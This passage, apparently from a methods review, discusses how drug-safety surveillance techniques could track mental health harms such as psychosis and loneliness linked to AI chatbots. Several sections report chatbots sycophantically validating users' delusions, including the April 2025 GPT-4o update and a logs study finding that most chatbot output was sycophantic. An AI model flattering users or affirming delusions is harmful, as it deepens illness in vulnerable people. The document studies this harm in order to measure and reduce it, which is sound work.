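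Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used a narrower definition when they searched patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They counted a case of AI psychosis only if the notes described chatbot use that had made psychosis worse. They put patients whose delusions featured AI, but whose notes mentioned no chatbot use, in a separate group. This distinction matters because someone can believe that an AI controls their thoughts without ever having used a chatbot. Each group had 28 people, so counting both would have doubled the total.

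Raters can disagree even when they share a definition. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, had pairs of clinically experienced raters read accounts of harm. For 70.8% of the accounts, the two raters agreed on whether delusions were present. Their kappa score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many accounts were too short to show how firmly the person had held a belief. A reporting form could include a direct question about this.

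A definition also has to specify what investigators are counting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among a given group with a given exposure. To answer that, a team has to decide whether to count people, conversations or messages, which can give very different numbers.

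### Collecting voluntary reports

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients, relatives and health professionals report suspected side effects. This is called spontaneous reporting because nobody has to seek out the cases. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the scheme to mental health harms from AI, and *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a similar public register. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more broadly for such systems, partly because companies know far more than governments about what happens after release.

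The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group. Between August 2025 and February 2026 the form collected 185 usable accounts, 95 from people who said a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, partners and others. The raters found delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. More than half of the 185 described social isolation, and four described a death by suicide. Among the 64 that gave a figure, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months.

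These accounts show that some people suffered severely while using chatbots, and they suggest what to investigate. They cannot show how often chatbots validate delusions, because people filled in the form only if they already suspected a chatbot was involved. Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection and make no claim about prevalence or cause.

Of the 86 accounts that said when the harm began, most gave a date between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April and expanded ChatGPT's memory the same month, though growing use could also explain the peak. The reporting form could have contributed too, because it opened in August, when people were most likely to report something recent. Someone who fell ill in December had only weeks to recognise the problem, find the group and write to it before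 data collection ended. A peak in mid-2025 could therefore appear even if harms had been steady. If a form stayed open for years, researchers could correct for this by comparing only the reports that arrived within, say, six months of each harm's onset.

Drug reports are also known to be biased, partly because people report serious events more readily than minor ones, as *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* explains. *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour* found that the Yellow Card scheme had 5.5 times as many reports of non-fatal suicidal behaviour as of suicide. Non-fatal self-harm outnumbers suicide by much more than that in the population, so deaths were overrepresented in the reports.

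Reports also tend to surge when a product is new and then decline. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes this pattern, called the Weber effect. A chatbot version that lasts four months may be replaced before its reports decline. Comparing its reports with this month's reports on an older version would make the new one look worse. Comparing reports from each version's first 90 days is fairer.

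### Turning reports into a signal

In disproportionality analysis, analysts look for signals in a large database by checking whether reports about one product mention a particular harm unusually often. The table illustrates this with invented reports about chatbots.

| | Delusions | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other products | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

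The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (60 ÷ 2,000) = 10% ÷ 3% = 3.3

The reporting odds ratio compares delusions with other complaints instead of with all reports:

(40 × 1,940) ÷ (360 × 60) = 3.6

The 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 2.4 to 5.4. It excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and most analysts would call this a signal.

The choice of comparison products can hide a signal, a problem drug researchers call masking. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 other reports concern a second chatbot with the same fault, and 100 of these describe delusions, compared with 30 of the other 1,000. Delusions then make up 6.5% of the comparison reports, and product X's ratio drops to 1.5. Masking would be a constant problem with chatbots because one product dominates the reports. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the Human Line Project's accounts, so including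 it in the comparison could mask a fault in a small companion app, but excluding it would leave few reports to compare with.

Some evidence suggests that these ratios reflect real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes an analysis of 15 pairs of drugs and harms on which European regulators had acted. The disproportionality results correlated with the relative risks from observational studies. But the researchers had picked pairs already known to be real, so the analysis is little help in estimating how often a signal is a false alarm.

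### How publicity can create a signal

Now suppose product X has 375 reports, of which 15 (4%) concern delusions. The share for the comparison products is still 3%, so the ratio is an unremarkable 1.3. A newspaper then publishes a frightening story about product X, which prompts readers who had not thought of reporting to do so. The number of delusion reports triples to 45 and nothing else changes. Delusions now account for 45 of 405 reports, or 11.1%, and the ratio rises to 3.7. This is higher than in the first example, although product X is no more dangerous than before.

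This is called stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias, and it may have affected reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking new weight-loss drugs. The European Medicines Agency began investigating these reports in 2023, and *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* argues that the investigation probably prompted more. European and American regulators both concluded that the evidence did not justify new warnings.

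*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles, published over about four months, that described only 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with complete data on severity, 35 reported a suicide. Only one article in 61 drew on police or medical documents, while 34 drew on chat logs or screenshots. Anyone who treated each article as a separate case would count some deaths several times and badly misjudge which harms are typical.

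Analysts can recalculate the ratio using only reports from before the first major news story. But they should keep the later reports, because publicity also brings out genuine cases that nobody had connected with a chatbot.

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they have the same problems. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records press coverage of a Danish study as an incident. Its AI-generated explanation describes the chatbots as a direct cause of worsening illness, although the Danish researchers had said their study could not show this. A separate entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits*, combines several lawsuits. One death could therefore enter a database three times, through a news story, a lawsuit and a study.

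Mengesha and colleagues found a more extreme example when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each with one instance, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests. The other three were composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the apparent increase in harm therefore probably came from OpenAI publishing an estimate.

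Some collections also mix reports of real patients with the results of tests. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) lists real suicides and delusions alongside chatbots' replies to a psychiatrist posing as a suicidal 14-year-old. The replies are alarming and worth fixing, but they do not belong in a count of cases because nobody was harmed. Similarly, a report of a drug side effect is valid only if there is an identifiable patient.

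### Why reports give no rates

Forty reports of delusions could come from a dangerous product with few users or a fairly safe one with many. The table shows what the same 40 reports would mean under different assumptions.

| Users of product X | Share of cases that anyone reports | Actual cases | Cases per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 800 | 8 |
| 10 million | 1% | 4,000 | 4 |
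| 100 million | 1% | 4,000 | 0.4 |

A disproportionality ratio compares reports with other reports, so it does not solve this. If 400 users of product X complained about a billing error, delusions would fall from 10% of its reports to 5%, and the ratio would drop from 3.3 to 1.7. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against using these ratios to estimate incidence or rank products by risk. It cites a review of 100 published analyses, which found that they often overstated their results.

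The Yellow Card study of depression and suicidal behaviour used prescribing data as a denominator, which gives a reporting rate but still misses unreported cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating trends in harm and exposure separately. If recorded harms rose by 50% while use doubled, harm per unit of use would have fallen by a quarter. This works if the share of harms that people report stays about the same. That share probably changed between 2024 and 2025, when chatbots and suicide became a major news story.

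AI companies do have a denominator, because they know how many people use their products. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave these estimates.

| What the conversations indicated | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

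The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares of users into about 560,000 people a week with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

These numbers are large, but they cover people in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years may count towards the 0.07%. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people became ill after they started using ChatGPT, and how many similar people became ill without it.

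OpenAI also points out that the figures are sensitive to small changes in measurement. As a hypothetical example, if 0.03% of users really showed signs of psychosis, and the software caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would flag 0.074% of users. About two-thirds of those flags would be mistakes. If engineers then cut the false-flag rate to 0.02%, the published figure would fall to 0.044% even though nobody's health had changed.

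The same announcement estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in real conversations by 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. These estimates cover the model's responses, not their effects on users. The clinicians who judged the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's February 2026 update described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new figures for users. Outsiders therefore could not tell from it whether the 0.07% had risen or fallen while the default model changed. A useful series would give the same three rates every month for each model version. Whenever the company changed its software for detecting distress, it could run the old and new software on the same conversations and publish both results.

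People still have to check what software flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material.

### Judging a single case

When a signal appears, assessors go back to the individual reports. They check whether the person took the drug before the harm began and whether anything else could explain the harm. They also check whether the person improved after stopping the drug (dechallenge) and whether the problem returned after restarting it (rechallenge).

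Published cases show how hard these questions are to answer about chatbots. *You're Not Crazy* describes a medical professional with no history of psychosis who began using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit". She came to believe that her dead brother might have left an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot may have fed the delusion, but severe sleep loss can contribute to psychosis even when no chatbot is involved.

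*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, some suggesting she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians thought the chatbot had contributed, along with other factors, but was not the primary cause. A chatbot may also affect how an existing illness develops. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who had improved little after six weeks of treatment and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot could have been sustaining his delusions despite the medicine, or the delusions could have been driving him to use the chatbot.

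If a patient's delusions fade after they stop using a chatbot, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot caused them. A patient who loses access in hospital usually starts antipsychotic medicine and sleeps properly at about the same time, and any of these changes could explain the improvement. Deliberately restarting a patient's chatbot use would be unethical, but people do go back on their own. If the same delusions return within days, while the patient is still taking medicine and sleeping well, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot caused them.

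Frequent updates make it hard to interpret the absence of a relapse when someone resumes using a chatbot. Someone who became ill using GPT-4o in April 2025 and opened ChatGPT again that September would probably have been talking to GPT-5, so staying well would not rule out GPT-4o as the cause. Checking whether symptoms fade when someone stops, or return when they resume, is also not much use for slow harms, which a short break may not reverse.

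Investigators of chatbot harms can read the chat logs, whereas a drug assessor often cannot be sure that the patient took the tablets. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' output was sycophantic, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. These logs include no comparison group. If the figure were just as high in equally long conversations with people who stayed well, sycophancy alone could not explain why these 19 became ill. The study recommends that companies share borderline cases as well as confirmed ones, which would provide part of the comparison.

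### Searching health records

Voluntary reports depend on someone suspecting a cause. In active surveillance, investigators search for cases themselves, usually in health records. The US drug regulator, for example, can query the records of many insurers and health systems to see whether a particular illness is more common among people taking a medicine than among people who are not.

A Danish team tried a simple form of this with chatbots. The researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. The notes covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients between September 2022 and June 2025. They found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients had possibly been harmed. The most common problems were delusions, in 11 patients, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in six. Another 32 patients seemed to be using chatbots in ways that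 might help, such as learning about their condition or easing loneliness.

Mentions of harmful use increased over the period. The study's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that this is probably partly because staff became more aware. He also thinks that there were many more cases than the 38 found, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Both points are sound, so the study cannot show how common the harm is or whether it is becoming more common.

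Bergson and colleagues found their 28 cases in the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, a rate of 0.013%. The Danish rate for delusions is similar, at 0.020%. But both rates depend on how often clinicians asked about chatbots and recorded the answer. If they recorded one case in ten, the true rates would be ten times higher.

The Vanderbilt team is also mistaken in saying that its figure converges with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The Vanderbilt figure is a share of patients over 40 months, while OpenAI's are a share of users in one week and a share of messages, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

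Two of the team's other findings are more useful as leads. Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, or clinicians may question new patients more about what they were doing when it began. Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but that period made up 23 of the 40 months, and chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users during it.

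Investigators have to avoid counting the same patient twice across sources. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a Becker's Behavioral Health summary of a newspaper survey of more than 100 clinicians, mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who had seen seven such patients in a year. Some of those seven may well be among Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients.

Hospitals could cheaply collect better data by asking every new psychiatric patient which chatbots they use, how often and for what, and recording the answers in a standard format. Investigators could then compare patients with and without psychosis. If 40% of people with a first psychotic episode had been using a chatbot for over an hour a day, compared with 25% of other new patients of the same age, the odds of heavy use would be twice as high in the first group. This comparison would not show whether the heavy use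 or the psychosis came first, but it would not depend on a doctor's hunch about whom to ask.

### Comparing people with themselves

People who use chatbots heavily differ from other people in many ways that health records do not show. In a self-controlled case series, researchers avoid this problem by studying only people who had the harm and comparing different periods in each person's life. The method came out of research on vaccine safety in the 1990s.

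As an invented example, take 100 people who each had a first psychotic episode during a particular year, and who each began using a chatbot heavily at some point in that year. The researchers expect any effect to appear in the first 30 days. If 20 of the episodes began in those 30 days and 80 in the other 335, then:

Rate ratio = (20 ÷ 30) ÷ (80 ÷ 335) = 2.8

Episodes were 2.8 times as frequent in the month after heavy use began. Genes, childhood and personality cannot explain the difference, because they did not change during the year. The method also needs no healthy comparison group, which makes it efficient for studying rare harms.

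It can still confuse cause and effect. Psychosis often starts with weeks of poor sleep and odd ideas, and a person in that state may sit up all night with a chatbot. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, a psychiatrist calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Researchers can check how many episodes began in the month before heavy use. If 15 of the 80 other episodes did, the illness probably caused at least some of the use. Chat logs would help them date the first strange messages, which may come well before a diagnosis.

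Researchers also have to account for how the illness changes chatbot use. Someone in a psychiatric ward may have no phone, so the weeks after an episode are not comparable to other periods without a chatbot.

The method works for an abrupt harm that follows a change in exposure. It cannot detect loneliness that builds up over two years of nightly use, because there is no sharp onset and no comparable period without the chatbot. It is also harder to use when an update reaches everyone at once. ChatGPT users who received the sycophantic GPT-4o all had it during roughly the same few days in April 2025, so researchers would need to compare them with people who did not use ChatGPT to rule out other events that week as the cause.

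If a signal survives these tests, a drug regulator can add a warning, restrict who may take the drug or withdraw it. An AI company can act much faster, as OpenAI did when it replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. But while a laboratory can still examine samples of a recalled drug, nobody can examine a replaced model unless the company keeps a copy. Regulators should therefore require companies to preserve a working copy of any version they withdraw for safety reasons, including its system prompt and memory settings.

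### How medicine handles products that change

Some medicines change too. Biological drugs, such as insulin and antibodies, come from living cells, and small differences in production can alter them. European rules therefore call for side-effect reports to include the brand and batch number.

Eprex, a drug for anaemia in people with kidney disease, shows why this matters. In 1998 its manufacturer replaced a stabilising ingredient but kept the name. Over the next few years, doctors saw a surge in a rare condition in which patients' own antibodies stop them making red blood cells. Investigators eventually linked most of the cases to the new formulation. If they had pooled data from all the years Eprex was sold, the earlier, safe years would have made the increase harder to detect. Reports about "ChatGPT" have the same problem, because they pool many more versions under one name.

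Flu vaccines change nearly every year to match the viruses in circulation. Manufacturers have no time for a large new trial, so they rely on what they know about earlier vaccines and watch each season's version closely in its first weeks. In 2010 Australia stopped giving seasonal flu vaccine to young children for several months after one manufacturer's product caused more convulsions with fever than expected.

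The closest equivalent for chatbots would be a quick survey of users after each new default model. As a rule, the number of people needed is 3 divided by the risk, so a survey of 100 people would probably catch a reaction that affects 3% of users, and a survey of 3,000 would catch one that affects one in 1,000. This could detect sudden distress or insomnia within weeks, but not a slow harm. An independent body would have to run the survey for the public to trust a reassuring result.

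The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical software that uses AI submit a plan listing the changes they expect to make and the tests each change must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A chatbot company could similarly commit to keeping traits such as sycophancy within a set range, and to extra monitoring if a new version fell outside it. The plan would have to include tests for harm, because users can like a version that is too sycophantic, as they did in OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update.

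### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A tablet has a fixed dose, but an hour with a chatbot can contain anything from help with spreadsheet formulas to encouragement of a delusion. Memory and personal settings also make the product different for each user, so the equivalent of a batch number would identify only part of the exposure.

When prescribing a drug, a doctor might avoid giving it to someone with a history of mania, and would arrange a follow-up visit. The prescription would also leave a dated record that investigators could search. Chatbot users get no such check and leave no trace in the health system. Families partly fill the gap because they often notice things the user does not. In the Human Line Project's accounts, the share describing a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher when someone else wrote the account than when the user did. But people who live alone,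 who may be at greater risk, have nobody to report for them.

Chatbot users often cannot find out which version they used, unlike patients, who can copy a medicine's batch number from the box. A reporting button inside the app could attach the version, date and settings automatically, with the user's permission. It would have to send the report to an independent body as well as the company, because otherwise the company would control the evidence about its own product, as it already controls access to most of its records.

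The greatest difference concerns slow, common harms. Psychosis is unusual enough for a family to ask what caused it, but people rarely look for a single cause of loneliness. If chatbots raised the number of severely lonely people in a population of 10 million from 228,000 to 287,000, they would have caused about a fifth of the cases, but none of the 287,000 could tell whether they belonged to that fifth, and almost nobody would file a report. A database with thousands of reports of delusions and none of loneliness would reflect what people notice and wouldn't show that delusions were the larger problem. Cohort studies and long trials are the right tools for studying loneliness.

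### What companies have to report

Several laws now require reports about AI, but they cover little of what an investigator of psychological harm would need.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies behind high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
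| Great Britain's rules on medical devices, since June 2025 | Manufacturers of devices, including some mental health software | Serious incidents and safety actions |
| California's companion chatbot law, from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and procedures for suicidal users |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms, and that no authority has to combine or publish the reports. California's and New York's laws on leading AI developers would not cover a single user's psychosis or suicide.

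Great Britain's rules are closer to pharmacovigilance. In August 2025, MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) announced new examples of incidents that manufacturers must report. In discussing them, it mentions therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. But the duty applies only to medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. A therapy app may qualify, but a general chatbot usually will not, even when millions of people use it for therapy. The MHRA also cites a review in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health tools reported adverse events in their main results, so the lack of recorded harm in the other trials is not evidence that those tools were safe.

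Some American states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's has applied since November 2025 and requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect in January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that California, Oregon and Washington all require yearly reports on how operators respond to suicidal users. Operators in Oregon and Washington must post these reports on a website, and a summary by the Oregon Legislature says that Oregon's must include the number of crisis referrals.

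From 1 July 2027, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires each operator to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, and to describe its procedures. The office will publish the data.

A count of referrals is a poor measure of harm. If an operator improved its software so that it recognised 80% of suicidal users instead of 40%, its count would double while its users became safer. An operator that recognised nobody would report zero. The count would also rise with the number of users, and readers could not correct for this from the reports alone, because the law allows them to include only listed items. The list leaves out the number of users, the version of the model and what happened to anyone after a referral.

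The reports would be far more useful with a small amendment to include monthly referrals for each version, the number of active users, and the results of a standard test of how many suicidal messages the operator's software recognises. Investigators could then see whether referrals per user changed when a new model arrived, and whether a better detector explained the change.

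## Combining evidence across versions and deciding when to act

A company about to release a model, or a regulator thinking of restricting it, will have long-term studies only of earlier versions. Each study may be too small to settle much on its own. Combining them helps, but how much depends on how alike the versions are.

### Partial pooling

Suppose three studies, each of a different model version, measured how much a year's use raised loneliness compared with no AI. The estimates are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.08. Only the first is clearly above zero on its own. Combining all three as estimates of a single effect would give a more precise answer but ignore any real differences between the versions.

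Partial pooling is a compromise. It assumes that each version has its own true effect and that these effects are scattered around an average. Here we take the standard deviation of that scatter, the spread between versions, to be 0.06. An estimate can then differ from the average because the version really is different or because of chance, and the two variances add:

0.06² + 0.08² = 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01

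Real differences make up 36% of the total, so partial pooling keeps 36% of each estimate's distance from the average:

Pooled effect = average + 0.36 × (own estimate − average)

The average effect is 0.13, and the three estimates become 0.16, 0.10 and 0.14. The second version now looks less safe than it did from its own study alone, because a low estimate from a small study is often partly due to chance.

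The standard error of the average is √(0.01 ÷ 3), or 0.058, which gives a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.25. Versions like these therefore do harm on average. A prediction for the next version must also allow for how far it may lie from the average:

√(0.058² + 0.06²) = 0.083

The range for the new model's true effect is 0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.083, or −0.03 to 0.30. The company could fairly say that nobody has shown this model to be harmful, even as critics fairly point out that the company's models have done harm on average. Studying more versions would not narrow the range much, because even if researchers knew the average exactly, the next version could still differ from it by about 0.12 in either direction.

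In practice nobody knows the spread either, and three studies are far too few to estimate it. Chance alone would often make three estimates differ by at least this much, so a common formula would put the spread at zero.

| Assumed spread between versions | Interval for the average | Range for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 to 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.30 |
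| 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.28 | −0.11 to 0.38 |

Researchers who accepted the estimate of zero spread between versions would be much too confident about the next release. They should show results for several plausible spreads, as in the table, until they have studied perhaps a dozen versions.

### Adding behavioural dose

The range is wide partly because the calculation treats the next version as a random draw. But researchers can measure a new model's behaviour on the day it comes out. Suppose the three versions scored 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 for relationship-seeking. Their effects then fit a straight line, with loneliness rising by 0.25 for each unit of that score. A new version that scored 0.3 would have a predicted effect of 0.075. Real results would not fit a line this exactly.

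The next table assumes that dose explains most of the differences between versions, which reduces the remaining spread from 0.06 to 0.02. The rows for 12 versions assume the same average and the same mix of doses.

| Versions studied | Dose of the next version | Range for its effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not used | −0.03 to 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.06 to 0.21 |
| 12 | Not used | 0.00 to 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
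| 12 | 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

Knowing the dose helps only a little with three versions, because the slope of the line is uncertain. With 12 versions, knowing the dose lets us distinguish a version that may be almost harmless from one that very probably is not.

### When past versions stop being a guide

All these predictions assume that the next version resembles the earlier ones. A dose of 1.5 would lie far outside the range studied, and the line might bend there, as it did for attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A chatbot that begins conversations unprompted may isolate people in a way that no earlier version could. If the company changed the model because of the earlier results, the next version is no longer a random draw, and the old average probably overstates its effect. People also change, and someone with five years' experience of chatbots may react differently from a beginner.

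Researchers can test their predictions by publishing them before each new study's results come out. In the three-version example, a new study with a standard error of 0.08 should produce an estimate between −0.09 and 0.36, a wider range than before because the study has its own chance error. If only six of ten new studies fall inside their 95% ranges, the old versions no longer reliably predict results for new ones.

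### Dating a claim and keeping a review alive

Iacono recommends that a study identify the exact system and when the tests ran, state which kind of claim it is making, and list the models released since, so that readers can tell which versions the claim covers. For important claims that could change quickly, he suggests rerunning a small set of revealing cases on the successor. He advises leaving the original analysis unchanged and publishing updates as dated additions. He also asks for a date or event that will trigger the next review. His own paper is due for review by 17 July 2027.

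Researchers can rerun their behaviour tests on each new model, although they can't repeat the two years that participants spent using the old one. A cohort study might therefore use test scores to say which later versions its results should apply to, as in this invented statement: "These results cover British adults who used ChatGPT for company from March 2027 to March 2029. We expect them to apply to later versions that score between 0.2 and 0.8 for relationship-seeking. We will review them by March 2030, or sooner if a version falls outside that range."

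A living review is an evidence summary that its editors update whenever new studies arrive, instead of every five years or so. For chatbots, it should record the model version, dates and measured traits for each study, because the year of publication is weak evidence of which model people used. Old studies should stay in, since they may be the only ones long enough to detect a slow harm.

Frequent updating also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose chatbots had no effect, and the editors ran an ordinary test for either benefit or harm at the 5% level after each of ten equal additions of data. They would have about a 10% chance of announcing a harm at least once, compared with 2.5% for a single test. They can avoid this by setting a stricter standard for the early tests, as committees that monitor drug trials do.

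### Comparing designs with different biases

Pooling reduces chance error but does not remove a bias that all the studies share. If each of the three studies had overstated the harm by 0.10, the true average would be 0.03. Researchers can guard against this by triangulation, which means comparing results from designs that are likely to be biased in different ways.

| Design | Likely bias | Effect on the estimate |
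|---|---|---|
| Comparing users with non-users | Lonely people are more likely to start | Overstates harm |
| Following established users | People it harmed have already left | Usually understates harm |
| Asking people to take a break | They expect to feel better | Overstates harm |
| Asking people to take a break | Lasting harm does not reverse | Understates harm |
| Assigning individuals to use or non-use | Their friends' AI use affects both groups | Understates harm |

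Suppose a comparison of users and non-users estimates the harm at 0.15, and a trial that assigned individuals estimates it at 0.05. If the researchers are right that the comparison overstates the harm and the trial understates it, the true value probably lies between the two. Averaging them to get 0.10 would hide this reasoning and suggest a precision that neither study has. A study in which people take a break from AI can't provide either limit, because it has biases in both directions.

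The designs must also address the same question. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that trials in which one person leaves a platform do not measure what would happen if everyone left.

Many kinds of evidence are not enough if they share a source of error. *After Babel* sets out seven lines of evidence against social media, including a poll of parents and Meta's own research on clinicians' opinions. Parents and clinicians see things that surveys miss, but they also read the same news stories, so their agreement adds less evidence than two independent measurements would.

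### Bradford Hill's considerations, applied to loneliness

In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that a link is causal. The table applies them to the claim that using chatbots makes people lonelier, with the evidence available in late 2026.

| Consideration | What it asks | Evidence on loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the link large? | No. Most estimates are around 0.1 standard deviations or less, small enough for confounding to explain |
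| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Partly. Folk and Dunn found a link with isolation, but the Replika trial found no difference |
| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to one particular outcome? | No, and loneliness has many other causes |
| Temporality | Does use come first? | Sometimes, but loneliness also comes before use |
| Gradient | Does more use go with more harm? | Unclear. Heavier users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but a break did not help them more in the Stanford one |
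| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes. Chatbots can take up time or make friends seem like hard work |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else researchers know? | Partly. Short-term relief fits only if the harm comes later or affects other people |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness slightly |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures do similar harm? | Perhaps, but researchers still dispute the harm from social media |

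Hill did not intend his list as a checklist, and adding up the favourable rows would be meaningless. Experiment and temporality deserve the most weight here, because confounding can fairly easily explain most of the others. The only experiment that found a benefit from stopping had a marginal result, and its participants were not blinded. The evidence leans towards a small, at least partly reversible effect of everyday use, but it provides almost no information about harm that builds up over years.

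Two of the considerations need adapting when the product changes. Studies of different versions may disagree because the versions have different effects, so inconsistent results are weaker evidence against a causal effect than usual. Researchers can also look for a gradient across versions as well as across people. If people who had not chosen their version were loneliest after using the versions with the highest behavioural dose, that would be better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users.

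### Minimum viable evidence

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that waiting for conclusive evidence has become part of the problem. They begin with Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 at age 14. A London inquest attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such harm occurs. Technology companies took years to provide data about her last months, according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*.

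They describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research, leaving the work to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives late or never, governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety work without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund (University of Cambridge).

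Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to *test* a remedy. At present, researchers usually have to show that a product causes harm before anyone tests a remedy. Orben and Matias want both to happen at once, because testing a remedy can reveal the harm. If loneliness fell when a chatbot stopped asking people to stay and talk, that would be evidence that the requests had contributed to it. Panels of affected people or members of the public could set the standard, as could "science courts", groups of experts who make rapid assessments.

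The standard would fall further for a company that obstructs independent research and keeps its own safety tests secret. Secrecy now protects a company from regulation, and this rule would reverse that incentive. It would need careful drafting, because missing data are not evidence of harm, and a small firm may simply be unable to afford safety studies.

Consumer Reports supports a public "Bad if true" list of possible harms for deciding what to test first. A harm would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. The listed harms would not count as proven, but companies could start designing remedies early.

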